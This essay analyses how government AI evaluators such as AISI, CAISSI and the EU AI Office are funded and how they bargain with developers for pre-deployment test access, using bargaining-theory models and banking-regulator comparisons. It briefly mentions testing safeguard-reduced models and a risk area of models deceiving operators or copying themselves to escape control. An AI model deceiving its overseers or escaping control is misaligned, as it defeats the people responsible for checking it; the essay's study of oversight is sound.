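# How to fund and structure government AI evaluators that negotiate access with the companies they test

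## What government AI evaluators do and what they negotiate over

A government AI evaluator is a publicly funded body that tests advanced AI models to learn what they can do, what harm people could do with them, and how well their safeguards hold. Such bodies are usually called institutes, whether or not they can also enforce rules. They test models from a small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Most institutes have no legal power over these developers, so they have to ask for access to a model, and the developer may refuse.

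### Three bodies and their names

The British institute came first. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to a Foundation Model Taskforce that the UK government announced in April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November, the month Britain hosted a global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and reports having more than 100 technical staff.

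The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It was first renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025), a change that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. By mid-October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* reports that President Trump's order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" when referring to the same technologies. The new name therefore does not mean that the centre tests a new kind of system,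 and CAISI in older documents is the same body as CAISSI.

CAISSI's institutional position is weak. In May 2026 it had no permanent legal standing, and bills to grant it had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The article also cited two former officials who said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. However, on 24 November the centre released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

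The European Union's AI Office dates from early 2024. Araujo and colleagues treat it as a contemporary of the British and American institutes rather than one of them, because it is a regulator with a much broader and stronger mandate under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It still does much of what an institute does: it has an AI safety unit, and its core activities include evaluating general-purpose models (those that can perform many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots). Other countries have followed the British example. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries with organisations like AISI.

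### Testing, contracting and enforcing

A public body can hold three roles, and it can hold one without the others. Testing is the technical work of measuring a model. Contracting for access means negotiating an access agreement, the contract or memorandum that sets what a developer lets the body test, when, and what the body may publish. Enforcing means making decisions that bind a developer, such as an order to hand over information or a fine.

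Some testing requires no contract. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 with open weights, meaning anyone can download the model's parameters and run it. CAISI was therefore able to assess it without Z.ai's help, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Contracts become necessary when the institute wants something the developer has not made public, above all an unreleased model.

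Government evaluators can contract with developers without having enforcement powers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the British institute "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe. CAISI's mandate likewise refers to voluntary agreements with developers.

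| Body, late 2026 | Tests models | Contracts for access | Enforces rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Yes | Yes, by voluntary agreement | No |
| CAISSI (US) | Yes | Yes, by voluntary agreement | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Possible, but the AI Act also provides a power to demand access | Yes, as part of the European Commission |

AISI and CAISI cannot compel access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe AISI as dependent on the goodwill of the leading companies. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a framework for testing advanced models, but the framework is voluntary. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not released the document or said when companies would begin to use it. The EU AI Office comes closest to combining testing and enforcement, since the AI Act lets the Commission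 demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a provider that withholds it.

### Pre-deployment testing

Most of the negotiation concerns pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model is released to customers or the public. The developer gives the institute's staff access to a finished or nearly finished model. The staff test the model on tasks in the risk areas they care about, try to break its safeguards, and report their findings to the developer and to other government officials. The developer then decides what to change and whether to release the model.

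The areas of risk have been fairly stable. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four. The first was dual-use capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack or with acquiring a weapon. The second was the effect of models on society, for instance through manipulation or bias. The third was safeguards, which the Department wanted to test by methods ranging from automated attacks on a whole system to close study of a single component. The fourth was signs that a model might escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself. The American centre concentrates on a narrower list of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

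Testers often want a different model from the one the public will get. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them. Testers who get only refusals learn something about these safeguards but very little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

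Testing early is useful because the developer can still act on the result by repairing a safeguard or holding the model back, whereas nobody can recall open weights after publication. Cavanaugh and Camilleri offer some evidence that early testing works, crediting AISI's pre-deployment evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. That count doesn't measure how many faults the testers miss, and the Department itself warned in 2023 that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a model's capabilities or establish that its safeguards work.

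### What each side brings

Developers can give evaluators early access to a model and a version with reduced safeguards. Technical information helps too, because testers who know how a company built and trained a model know better where to look. The AI Security Institute reports that its collaborations with companies give it "privileged access" to their development approaches. Testers also need enough time, because those who have to stop early are likely to underestimate a model. In 2023, the Department named evaluators' underestimation of capabilities as a research problem. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements covers early models, reduced safeguards and testing in classified settings, but mentions no minimum testing period.

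Each kind of access poses a different problem for the developer. A copy of a model without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks, and technical information includes trade secrets. Time may be the hardest thing to give, because a developer that waits for the testers may have to postpone a launch while its competitors proceed. Early access is of little use to an institute that gets too few days to test the model.

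The institute can first offer expertise in return. When Microsoft signed its agreement with the American centre, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that the centre's technical, scientific and national security expertise complemented the company's own testing, as News Ghana reported in *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Her remark is weak evidence, because companies usually compliment their partners when they sign agreements. The institute also has competitors on general technical skill, since a developer can hire capable testers or pay a private firm.

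A developer that wants to know whether its model gives away something really dangerous has few places to ask besides a government evaluator. To judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon would work, for example, a tester may need classified information. For this reason, the Department argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. The American agreements provide for work in classified environments, and experts from several agencies take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

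Companies also struggle to produce credible findings alone. In 2023 most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. A public body without a commercial stake can supply some of the missing assurance. Crampton made a similar point, calling rigorous testing essential to "building trust and confidence" in remarks quoted by Fox Business in *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. But a good result will not reassure customers much if they suspect that the developer could have buried a bad one. The assurance therefore depends on the institute being free to reach an unwelcome conclusion and to tell somebody about it.

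Finally, evaluators can offer developers goodwill with government. CAISI's mandate makes it the industry's primary point of contact within the US government for testing and joint research. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies on 30 November 2026 to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). A developer may reasonably think that cooperating now will make government more receptive to its concerns later.

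The institute cannot promise this goodwill, because it belongs to the government as a whole. In the clearest case, Anthropic had a renegotiated testing agreement with the American centre in the spring of 2026, yet the Pentagon, as Tom's Hardware noted, had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen restrictions on autonomous weapons. A foreign institute can promise even less. Britain is home to no major AI developer, and the White House at one point reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review, a dispute The Indian Express covered in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

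### Regulatory capture

An institute that depends on the companies it tests raises concerns about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. In the classic economic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries commonly seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the state can do things they cannot, such as keeping out new competitors or supporting prices. An industry's few firms organise because each has a great deal at stake, while each member of the public loses only a little and most never learn of the matter. Politicians respond to the side that brings votes and money. One of Stigler's examples was that American states in the early 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks competed more directly with the railways.

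Stigler's argument applies only partly to a body like AISI, which cannot block a rival's product or fix a price, so a developer has less to gain by capturing it. But an institute could still soften or delay a report, or avoid the tests most likely to embarrass a company whose next model it hopes to test. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts worry the first institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. AISI's hiring of senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind adds to this concern, but much of the relevant skill is at those companies, so a rule against such hiring would deprive the institute of a good part of its expertise.

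Companies can also influence an evaluator through the politicians who oversee it, which is closer to Stigler's account, in which the industry deals with politicians. Critics of CAISSI's new reporting line told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to technology companies. Others in the same report thought that closeness to the White House could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Some of the centre's service to industry can be explained without capture, because it is open policy. Its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments.

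### The design problem

The Associated Press compared the testing of AI models with that of cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. It can buy a car from a dealer without the manufacturer's consent. AI evaluators can't buy an unreleased model, with or without its safeguards, so for the tests that matter most, an institute without legal powers depends on the company it is testing for access.

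## Does guaranteed funding weaken the institute's bargaining position?

An institute that asks developers for access gets its money from a third party, usually a government. Guaranteed funding arrives whether or not the institute reaches agreements with developers, while conditional funding depends on it signing agreements, completing tests or meeting some other stated target. Someone designing the institute might suspect that guaranteed funding makes it a weaker negotiator and that some financial pressure would help.

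The institute's bargaining position is weaker if it can expect less favourable terms, such as fewer days of testing or a model with its safeguards still in place. The chance of reaching any agreement is separate, and funding can improve the expected terms while lowering that chance, or the reverse.

### Three versions of the claim

One argument is that guaranteed funding weakens the institute's bargaining position by removing urgency. Staff who know they will be paid next year regardless would have no pressing reason to close a deal, so they would let the talks drift while the developer releases its model.

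In the mandate version of the argument, an institute whose founding document requires it to test advanced models cannot credibly threaten to walk away from negotiations. A developer that knows this can offer a short test of a heavily safeguarded model and expect the institute to accept.

In the political version of this argument, the ministers or legislators who set the guaranteed budget want to see models tested, and they can still cut the budget or replace the director if no tests take place. The institute's negotiators therefore act as if its funding depended on signing an access agreement.

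Only the urgency version is an objection to guaranteed funding itself. An institute with a duty to test would face the mandate problem however it was funded, and the political version amounts to a complaint that the funding is not guaranteed enough. Araujo and colleagues made a related argument in 2024, based on law rather than money. They thought that being part of government had probably helped institutes negotiate access, because companies that refuse voluntary testing risk stronger enforcement later.

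### Nash's solution, with numbers

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) is the usual starting point for questions like this. It considers two people who can both gain by cooperating but can do so in more than one way. If they fail to agree, each gets a no-agreement outcome, which later writers call the disagreement point. Nash set out conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, including that no other available bargain is better for both people, that people in identical positions do equally well, and that removing options they would not have chosen makes no difference. He proved that only one bargain meets these conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two people's gains over their no-agreement outcomes.

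When the sides can pay each other in money or something like it, the rule gives each side its no-agreement outcome plus half of the remaining gain. If an agreement is worth T in total, and the no-agreement outcomes are *a* for the institute and *b* for the developer, the institute gets a + (T − a − b)/2.

This example uses invented numbers. Access creates 60 units of value, as knowledge for the public and as repairs and credibility for the developer. The terms of the agreement determine how much each gets. The institute's budget is 40. Without an agreement, the developer launches at once and gets 20. If it signs, it waits for the testers and gives up that 20.

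With guaranteed funding, an agreement is worth 100 units in total, made up of the institute's budget of 40 and 60 from access. Without an agreement, the institute has 40 and the developer has 20, so agreeing adds 40 units, which the two sides split equally. The institute ends with 60, its budget plus 20 units of value from access, and the developer ends with 40.

Now suppose the institute receives its budget only if it signs. Its no-agreement outcome drops to 0, the gain left to split rises to 80, and each side gets 40 of it. The institute ends with 40, which only equals its budget, while the developer ends with 60. In practice, this might be an agreement that lets the institute report a completed test but gives it too little time or too restricted a version of the model to learn much. The developer does better because the institute now needs an agreement to get paid and will accept worse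 terms to get one, even though the developer has no more power over its model than before.

A law that bars release without testing changes the numbers much more. The developer's outcome without an agreement might fall to −40, because it would have paid to build a model it cannot sell. With guaranteed funding, the two sides then split a gain of 100 units from agreeing. Each takes 50, and the institute ends with 90.

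| Funding | Untested release | Institute without a deal | Developer without a deal | Institute with a deal | Developer with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | Legal | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Conditional | Legal | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Guaranteed | Barred | 40 | −40 | 90 | 10 |
| Conditional | Barred | 0 | −40 | 70 | 30 |

The institute gains 20 units from guaranteed funding and 30 from the bar on release, and neither gain depends on whether the other measure is in place. Changing the invented numbers would change the size of these gains but not their direction.

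In this model, the size of a guaranteed budget has no effect on the terms of a deal. Raising it from 40 to 80 would give the institute 40 more with or without a deal, so the gain from agreeing would stay the same. Only the part of its funding that depends on signing affects the terms, and each unit of that funding makes them half a unit worse for the institute. The British case is consistent with this, though one case proves little. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported the threat to AISI's access and described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. A larger budget can also help in ways the model leaves out, by paying for expertise that makes a test more useful to the developer or for research that needs no developer's permission.

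### How far to trust the halves

Nash assumed two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and fully know each other's preferences. The equal split also requires terms that the sides can divide finely, with each extra unit worth as much to a side as the last. Testing days come fairly close to this, but permission to publish an unwelcome finding doesn't, because partial permission may be worth nothing.

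In Nash's own example of bargaining without money, Bill and Jack barter a handful of objects. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the scales Nash gave them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Because the scales are arbitrary, the two gains can't be compared, and Bill and Jack have no common unit in which to split the gain evenly. An access agreement is closer to this barter than to a sale. The side with less to lose if negotiations fail still generally gets better terms, but nobody should expect to calculate the terms of a real agreement from this principle.

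Conditional funding looks worse if the institute is the less skilled negotiator. If the developer's lawyers are better and the institute gets only a third of the remaining gain, it ends with about 53 under guaranteed funding with no bar on release, but only about 27 under conditional funding. Because 27 is less than its budget, the institute would be keeping the rest of its money by accepting terms that did it more harm than the access was worth.

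### Who loses from delay

Nash left out the haggling itself, which Ariel Rubinstein modelled in 1982 as a series of alternating offers. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys this and similar models. In Rubinstein's model, one side proposes a split, and the other either accepts or makes a counter-offer after a delay. This can go on forever, but delay makes any deal worth less. Before making an offer, each side works out what the other could get by refusing, and offers exactly that much. Under Rubinstein's assumptions, only one outcome is possible if every threat must be believable, and the two sides agree on it immediately.

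The more patient side gets the larger share of the gain from a deal. When offers follow each other quickly, each side's share is the other side's rate of loss from delay divided by the sum of the two rates. If the developer loses 3% of the value of a deal with each week's delay and the institute loses 1%, the institute gets three quarters. If each side instead loses a fixed amount for every week without a deal, the side that loses less takes all or nearly all of the gain, however small the difference.

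Guaranteed funding improves the terms an institute can expect, contrary to the urgency argument. An institute that will run out of money in March will be under pressure to accept worse terms in February, and a safe budget removes that pressure.

But the institute has another reason to hurry, which more funding can't remove, because a pre-deployment test loses most of its value once the model is released. Where testing is voluntary, the developer can release the model on the date it chooses, with or without an agreement, so delay hurts the institute far more than the developer. If the law barred the release of untested models, delay would also hurt the developer, which would have to hold its model back while its competitors kept selling theirs. Which side delay hurts therefore depends more on the law than on the institute's budget.

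A better defence of financial insecurity comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that money, strength and the ability to bear losses do not always help a negotiator. A government too weak to collect taxes, he noted, may receive aid that it would not get if it could manage its own affairs. Similarly, an institute close to shutting down might get generous access, but only from developers that want it to survive. Once its survival depended on them, the institute would have good reason to avoid upsetting them, which is the capture problem again.

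### Income during talks and the option to leave

"No agreement" can mean that talks drag on or that they end for good. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two reasons for settling, impatience and the risk that talks will break down. They showed that in both cases the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the motive to settle becomes very small, but the right disagreement point depends on which motive the parties have.

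In a strike over wages, the disagreement point should be what the firm and the workers receive while the strike continues, according to the survey by Binmore and colleagues. A job elsewhere is an outside option, which a worker can take only by leaving. It affects the bargain only if it pays more than the worker would get by staying. In that case, the worker gets the value of the outside job and the firm keeps the rest.

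The institute receives guaranteed funding while it negotiates, so the funding directly affects the terms. So does the revenue a developer earns during the talks from models it already sells. Launching the new model is more like leaving the talks, because it ends the chance to test that model before release.

In the illustration, this helps the institute. Suppose the developer can collect its 20 only by ending the talks, and gets nothing from this model while they continue. The two sides then split the 60 units of access value equally, 30 each. The developer's threat to launch isn't credible, because it would get 20 by leaving instead of 30 by agreeing, so the institute with guaranteed funding ends with 70 instead of 60. If launching at once were worth 45, the threat would be credible, and the developer would get 45 of the 60 units while the institute kept the other 15.

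There is some experimental support for this treatment of outside options. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared it with the common practice of treating outside options as the disagreement point, and found that it predicted their subjects' bargains well. But the theory is fragile, because it depends on when a bargainer can leave. In the standard version, a bargainer can leave only after refusing the other side's offer. The survey cites work by Avner Shaked in which a bargainer can leave only after the other side refuses an offer, and can therefore present that offer as final. The other side believes this threat in only some of the model's outcomes. A developer that announces a launch date along with its last offer is in much the same position as Shaked's bargainer.

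A budget is partly conditional if the government pays the institute throughout the talks but would stop paying if they collapsed. According to the survey, what a side receives after a breakdown affects the deal more as the risk of breakdown grows relative to the losses from delay. Such a budget would therefore weaken the institute most when talks were going badly.

### The cost of asking for more

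The analysis so far has assumed that each side knows what the other would accept, so every negotiation ends in a deal. In practice, an institute does not know how much delay or disclosure a developer will tolerate, and the developer has good reason to understate it.

In a second illustration, only the developer knows the most it will concede, and the institute considers any figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. The institute makes one demand, *x*, and loses *L* if the developer refuses. The developer accepts with probability (100 − x)/100, so the institute's expected gain is x(100 − x)/100 − Lx/100. This is largest when x = (100 − L)/2.

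An institute that loses nothing when a negotiation fails demands 50, and half of its negotiations fail. If it loses 40 from each failure, it demands 30, and 30% of its negotiations fail. Guaranteed funding therefore gets the institute better terms when it reaches a deal, but it reaches fewer deals. The urgency version is correct about the chance of a deal, which is separate from the institute's bargaining position.

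Getting better deals may justify getting fewer of them, but not if other people bear the losses when talks fail. Suppose the public gains whatever the developer concedes, and loses 40 when talks fail and an untested model goes on sale. An institute that is unaffected by that loss asks for too much. If its staff already care about public safety and a funding rule also penalizes them when talks fail, the institute counts the loss twice and asks for too little.

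| Loss the institute feels | Its best demand | Talks that fail | Expected benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 5 |
| 40 | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| 80 | 10 | 10% | 5 |

The middle row is the best case for conditional funding. If the staff were indifferent to failure, putting 40 units of budget at risk would make them choose as the public would want. But people who join a safety institute are seldom indifferent to whether it tests anything, so adding a financial penalty may lead to the situation in the bottom row. A funding rule would also probably count signed agreements or completed tests, which are easy to count, and an institute could satisfy such a rule by accepting poor terms. Regulators that depend on fees from the companies they review face a similar temptation.

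When both sides have private information, some worthwhile deals fail even if the incentives are sensible. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller and a buyer of a single object, each of whom knows only their own valuation. They assumed that the ranges of possible valuations overlap and that every value within them is possible. They proved that no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, so long as both can refuse to take part and nobody outside subsidises them. The buyer has a reason to understate their valuation and the seller has a reason to overstate theirs, which prevents some sales that would benefit both.

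In their main example, both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25. About 44% of worthwhile deals therefore fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible gain is lost.

The theorem is about selling a single object at a price, which access is not, and it has limits even for ordinary sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an example in which each side has only two possible valuations and a fixed price captures all the gains from trade. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014), Garratt and Pycia changed the assumption about how people value money and found that efficient trade is possible if the traders' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information. In *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*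 (2007), McAfee showed that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. This is modest encouragement for an institute that wants to offer every developer the same terms.

Legal power can bring both better terms and more deals, whereas changing the funding only trades one for the other. In the second illustration, if a law makes failure 60 units worse for every developer, as in the first, the most a developer will concede ranges from 60 to 160. An institute that feels no loss from failure then raises its demand from 50 to 80, yet its failure rate falls from 50% to 20%. One that feels a loss of 40 demands 60 and never fails. Such a law would also change the public's loss from failure, because a model would stay off the market after a failed negotiation instead of being released untested.

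### Duties that weaken and duties that strengthen

The mandate version of the argument has a good deal of theory behind it. Schelling described how American officials who are free to negotiate the best arrangement they can with foreign governments may be unable to hold any position, because their partners believe the United States would rather concede than end the talks. An institute whose only instruction is to test advanced models has the same problem. Guaranteed funding doesn't help much, because the institute would still consider it a failure of duty to go without a test.

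Schelling's remedy was to give the negotiator less freedom. If Congress has fixed the officials' position in law and clearly will not meet again in time to change it, their negotiating partners have to take it seriously. He illustrated the point with a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The man makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and shows it to the seller. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

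A mandate could work the same way, for example by requiring the institute to test models but forbidding it to sign any agreement that falls short of stated minimum terms, such as a number of days of access or a version with reduced safeguards. The institute could then turn down a poor offer without failing in its duty, and its negotiators could truthfully say that they had no choice. Negotiating with several developers would also help, because the institute could argue that it would have to extend any concession to all of them. Schelling warned that a commitment based on reputation works only if outsiders can see both the demand and the result, so an institute that keeps its agreements secret loses most of this advantage.

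The institute's commitment to minimum terms carries two risks. The first is that the developer may have made a commitment of its own, such as a company policy against letting any model without safeguards leave its premises. If the two commitments are incompatible, no test takes place. The second is that someone else can release the institute from its commitment. In Schelling's example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A developer could likewise ask a minister to waive the minimum terms, and the commitment would then hold only if the minister refused.

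### Ministers who want to see tests

A formally guaranteed budget can lose most of its value as a bargaining asset if ministers punish the institute when talks fail. In the first illustration, suppose that the institute keeps its budget of 40 without a deal, but displeased ministers block an appointment or reduce its role in government, which is as bad for it as losing 30 units. Its no-agreement outcome is then 10 instead of 40. If the company can legally release its model untested, the institute ends with 45 instead of 60, and only 5 of those units come from access.

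Politicians can do such damage quickly. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the post of CAISI director after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The article also reports that observers expected the centre to turn from safety to accelerating AI at the start of President Trump's term, but it kept testing models through the change of priorities. That is some evidence against a pessimistic view of this political risk.

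In Britain the pressure comes more from ambition. Business Standard reported that Prime Minister Burnham was at the United Nations promoting AISI for a leading role in AI regulation and safety in the same week that the threat to its access became public. A prime minister who has staked some prestige on an institute has a reason to want an agreement soon, and developers can see that. But ministers' attention can also strengthen the institute's position. Schelling observed that governments often make public statements before a negotiation to rouse opinion against concessions. A minister's promise that AISI will test every major model makes the institute more willing to accept poor terms, while a promise about the quality of the tests makes a poor agreement embarrassing too.

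### Which version survives under which powers

The mandate and political versions of the argument both hold where the institute has no legal powers, as in Britain and the United States. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the US administration could not make testing of advanced models compulsory on its own authority. The developer can launch without a deal, so an institute that must test, or whose ministers insist on tests, has little to bargain with except the usefulness of its work. The urgency version is wrong about the terms of deals but still has some force when applied to lost deals, and more here than elsewhere, because each lost deal may mean that a model is released untested.

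A voluntary institute can benefit from the prospect of legislation. In the first illustration, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that refusing access provokes a ban on releasing untested models before the developer can launch. The developer's expected outcome without an agreement falls from 20 to 5, and the institute with guaranteed funding ends with 67.5 instead of 60. This is the effect Araujo and colleagues described, and it shrinks if companies stop believing that legislation is coming. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, a 2024 critique of AISI, called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach.

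A backstop power, which lets an institute legally compel access if voluntary negotiation fails, removes much of the mandate version of the problem. The nearest example is the EU AI Office, whose demands for access are backed by fines. Officials with such a power can carry out their duty without the developer's consent, as long as the expected fine outweighs what the developer gains by refusing. In the illustration, a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 200 lowers the developer's no-agreement outcome from 20 to 0 and gives the institute another 10 units. Testers will still want help that is hard to compel, such as an engineer's frank advice about where to look. The political version remains in a different form, because somebody has to decide to use the power against a large company.

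A bar on releasing untested models reverses the result in the mandate version. The developer now needs the test, so an institute with a duty to carry it out can wait for an acceptable offer. Even conditional funding gives the institute 70 under the bar, against 60 for guaranteed funding without it. Political pressure is likely to change direction, with ministers who want a popular model on the market pressing the institute to finish early or grant an exemption. Secure funding would help the institute resist them. But it would also mean that delay did little harm to the institute while hurting the developer and its customers, so a body with this much power needs its own deadline.

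## Choosing who pays: taxpayers, levies, fees or the tested company

The source of an institute's money partly determines how secure its budget is. The money can come from general taxation, a levy on the industry, fees for particular tests, a pooled fund, or the developer whose model the institute is testing. These sources differ in who can cut off the money, who gains from a lenient finding, and how much the public pays.

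| Source | Who can cut it off | Who gains from a lenient finding | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Ministers and legislators | Developers, and ministers who want their investment | The whole budget |
| Industry levy | The legislature that imposed it | Developers, though none can reward the institute through its payment | Little directly, but prices may rise |
| User fees | A developer that declines the test or goes elsewhere | Developers, and an institute that wants their repeat business | Little directly, but prices may rise |
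| Pooled fund | The contributors if it is voluntary, the legislature if not | Developers, and evaluators only if the fund's administrator rewards leniency | Little directly, but prices may rise |
| Direct payment | The tested developer | The developer and the evaluator | Nothing directly, but the findings are the least trustworthy |

### General taxation

Governments fund AISI and its American counterpart, so no developer can punish them by withholding a payment. Developers can still lobby the ministers and legislators who set the budget. Those politicians may also have their own reasons to prefer a mild report, such as wanting a company to build data centres in their country.

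One economic argument for public money is that private producers invest too little in the tests themselves. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model investment in benchmarks, the standard tests that people use to compare AI models. A valid benchmark benefits everyone who relies on its scores, but a private producer captures only a fraction of that benefit, so it stops investing while further spending would still be worthwhile for society. This underinvestment matters more as models improve, because a useful test item must be near the limit of what the best models can do, and few experts can write such items.

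This argument supports collective funding, but the money need not come from taxpayers. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should pay because they introduce the risks and profit from the products. They cite economic work on safety regulation, which holds that companies engaged in risky activities know the most about the risks but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them.

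Public money and levies are both common ways to fund banking supervision. *Who pays for banking supervision?*, a study of 90 bank supervisors, found that central banks were more likely to use public money, while separate financial authorities were more likely to charge the banks a levy. A government that moved its AI institute from taxes to a levy would be adopting a funding method already common in banking supervision.

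### An industry levy

A levy is a compulsory charge set by a formula. A company owes it whether or not it agrees to a test, which protects the institute's bargaining position. In the earlier invented example, the institute's budget is 40, access creates 60 units of value, and the developer gets 20 by launching without a deal. If taxpayers supply the budget, the institute ends with 60 and the developer with 40. If the developer pays the 40 as a levy, it loses that sum with or without a deal, so the terms of the deal stay the same. The institute still ends with 60, and the developer ends with 0.

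The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, recovers most of its budget from its licensees. It charges them hourly user fees for particular reviews and inspections, and annual fees that work more like a levy. Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, so a reactor owner who dislikes a finding can't shrink the budget by withholding payment.

The commission is only a partial model for an AI institute. Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence, so the commission's licensees have to deal with it however it is funded. British and American developers can release a model untested, and could still do so if they had to pay a levy.

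A British levy that covered all the major AI developers would have to be charged on something like sales to British customers, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but most of the others are based abroad. A foreign company might respond by releasing its models later in Britain or by asking its own government to object.

### User fees and bank supervision

A company owes a user fee only when it undergoes a particular review, so user fees are a form of conditional funding for a voluntary institute. In the same example, suppose the developer pays the 40 only if it signs. Without a deal, the institute has nothing and the developer has 20, which leaves 40 units to split. The institute ends with 20, half its budget, compared with 40 under conditional government funding. The fee is worse because it also makes signing more expensive for the developer.

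The problem is smaller where a company cannot sell its product without the review, as with US drug approval, which drug companies help fund through fees. It is larger where the company can choose its reviewer, as American banks can.

Banking is a natural place to study how funding affects a regulator's incentives, as Kisin and Manela (2014) did in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is the only one of the four federal banking agencies funded almost entirely by examination fees, according to American Banker's *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest*. A national bank can convert to a state charter, and the OCC then loses that bank's fees.

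Critics of fee funding often cite the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks and was funded by fees from them. Its largest payer, Washington Mutual, collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in US history. Supervisors had rated the bank fundamentally sound until six days earlier. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a study of US bank supervision, cites a congressional investigation that largely blamed the collapse on delayed corrective action by the OTS and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC gets most of its money from insurance premiums, which banks owe regardless of which agency examines them, so dependence on examination fees can't explain its share of the delay.

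Congress abolished the OTS in 2011 and moved supervision of its banks to the OCC and the FDIC. The banks then recognised more of their bad loans, and their ratio of nonperforming loans rose by about 0.4 percentage points, or roughly 30% of the average ratio for all banks and savings institutions. The new supervisors were evidently stricter, but one of them, the OCC, is also funded by fees, so fee funding alone can't explain why the OTS was lax. Its reliance on one very large payer, or the skills and habits of its staff, may have mattered more.

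*Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, a summary of the same study, links state bank supervisors' leniency to more bank failures and costlier rescues. It attributes the difference in leniency between regulators to how much they cared about the local economy and how much staff and money they had. It found no support for corruption, including the prospect of jobs in the industry, as a cause. A tax-funded AI institute could be lenient for similar reasons if its government badly wanted to host AI companies.

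### Pooled funds and direct payment

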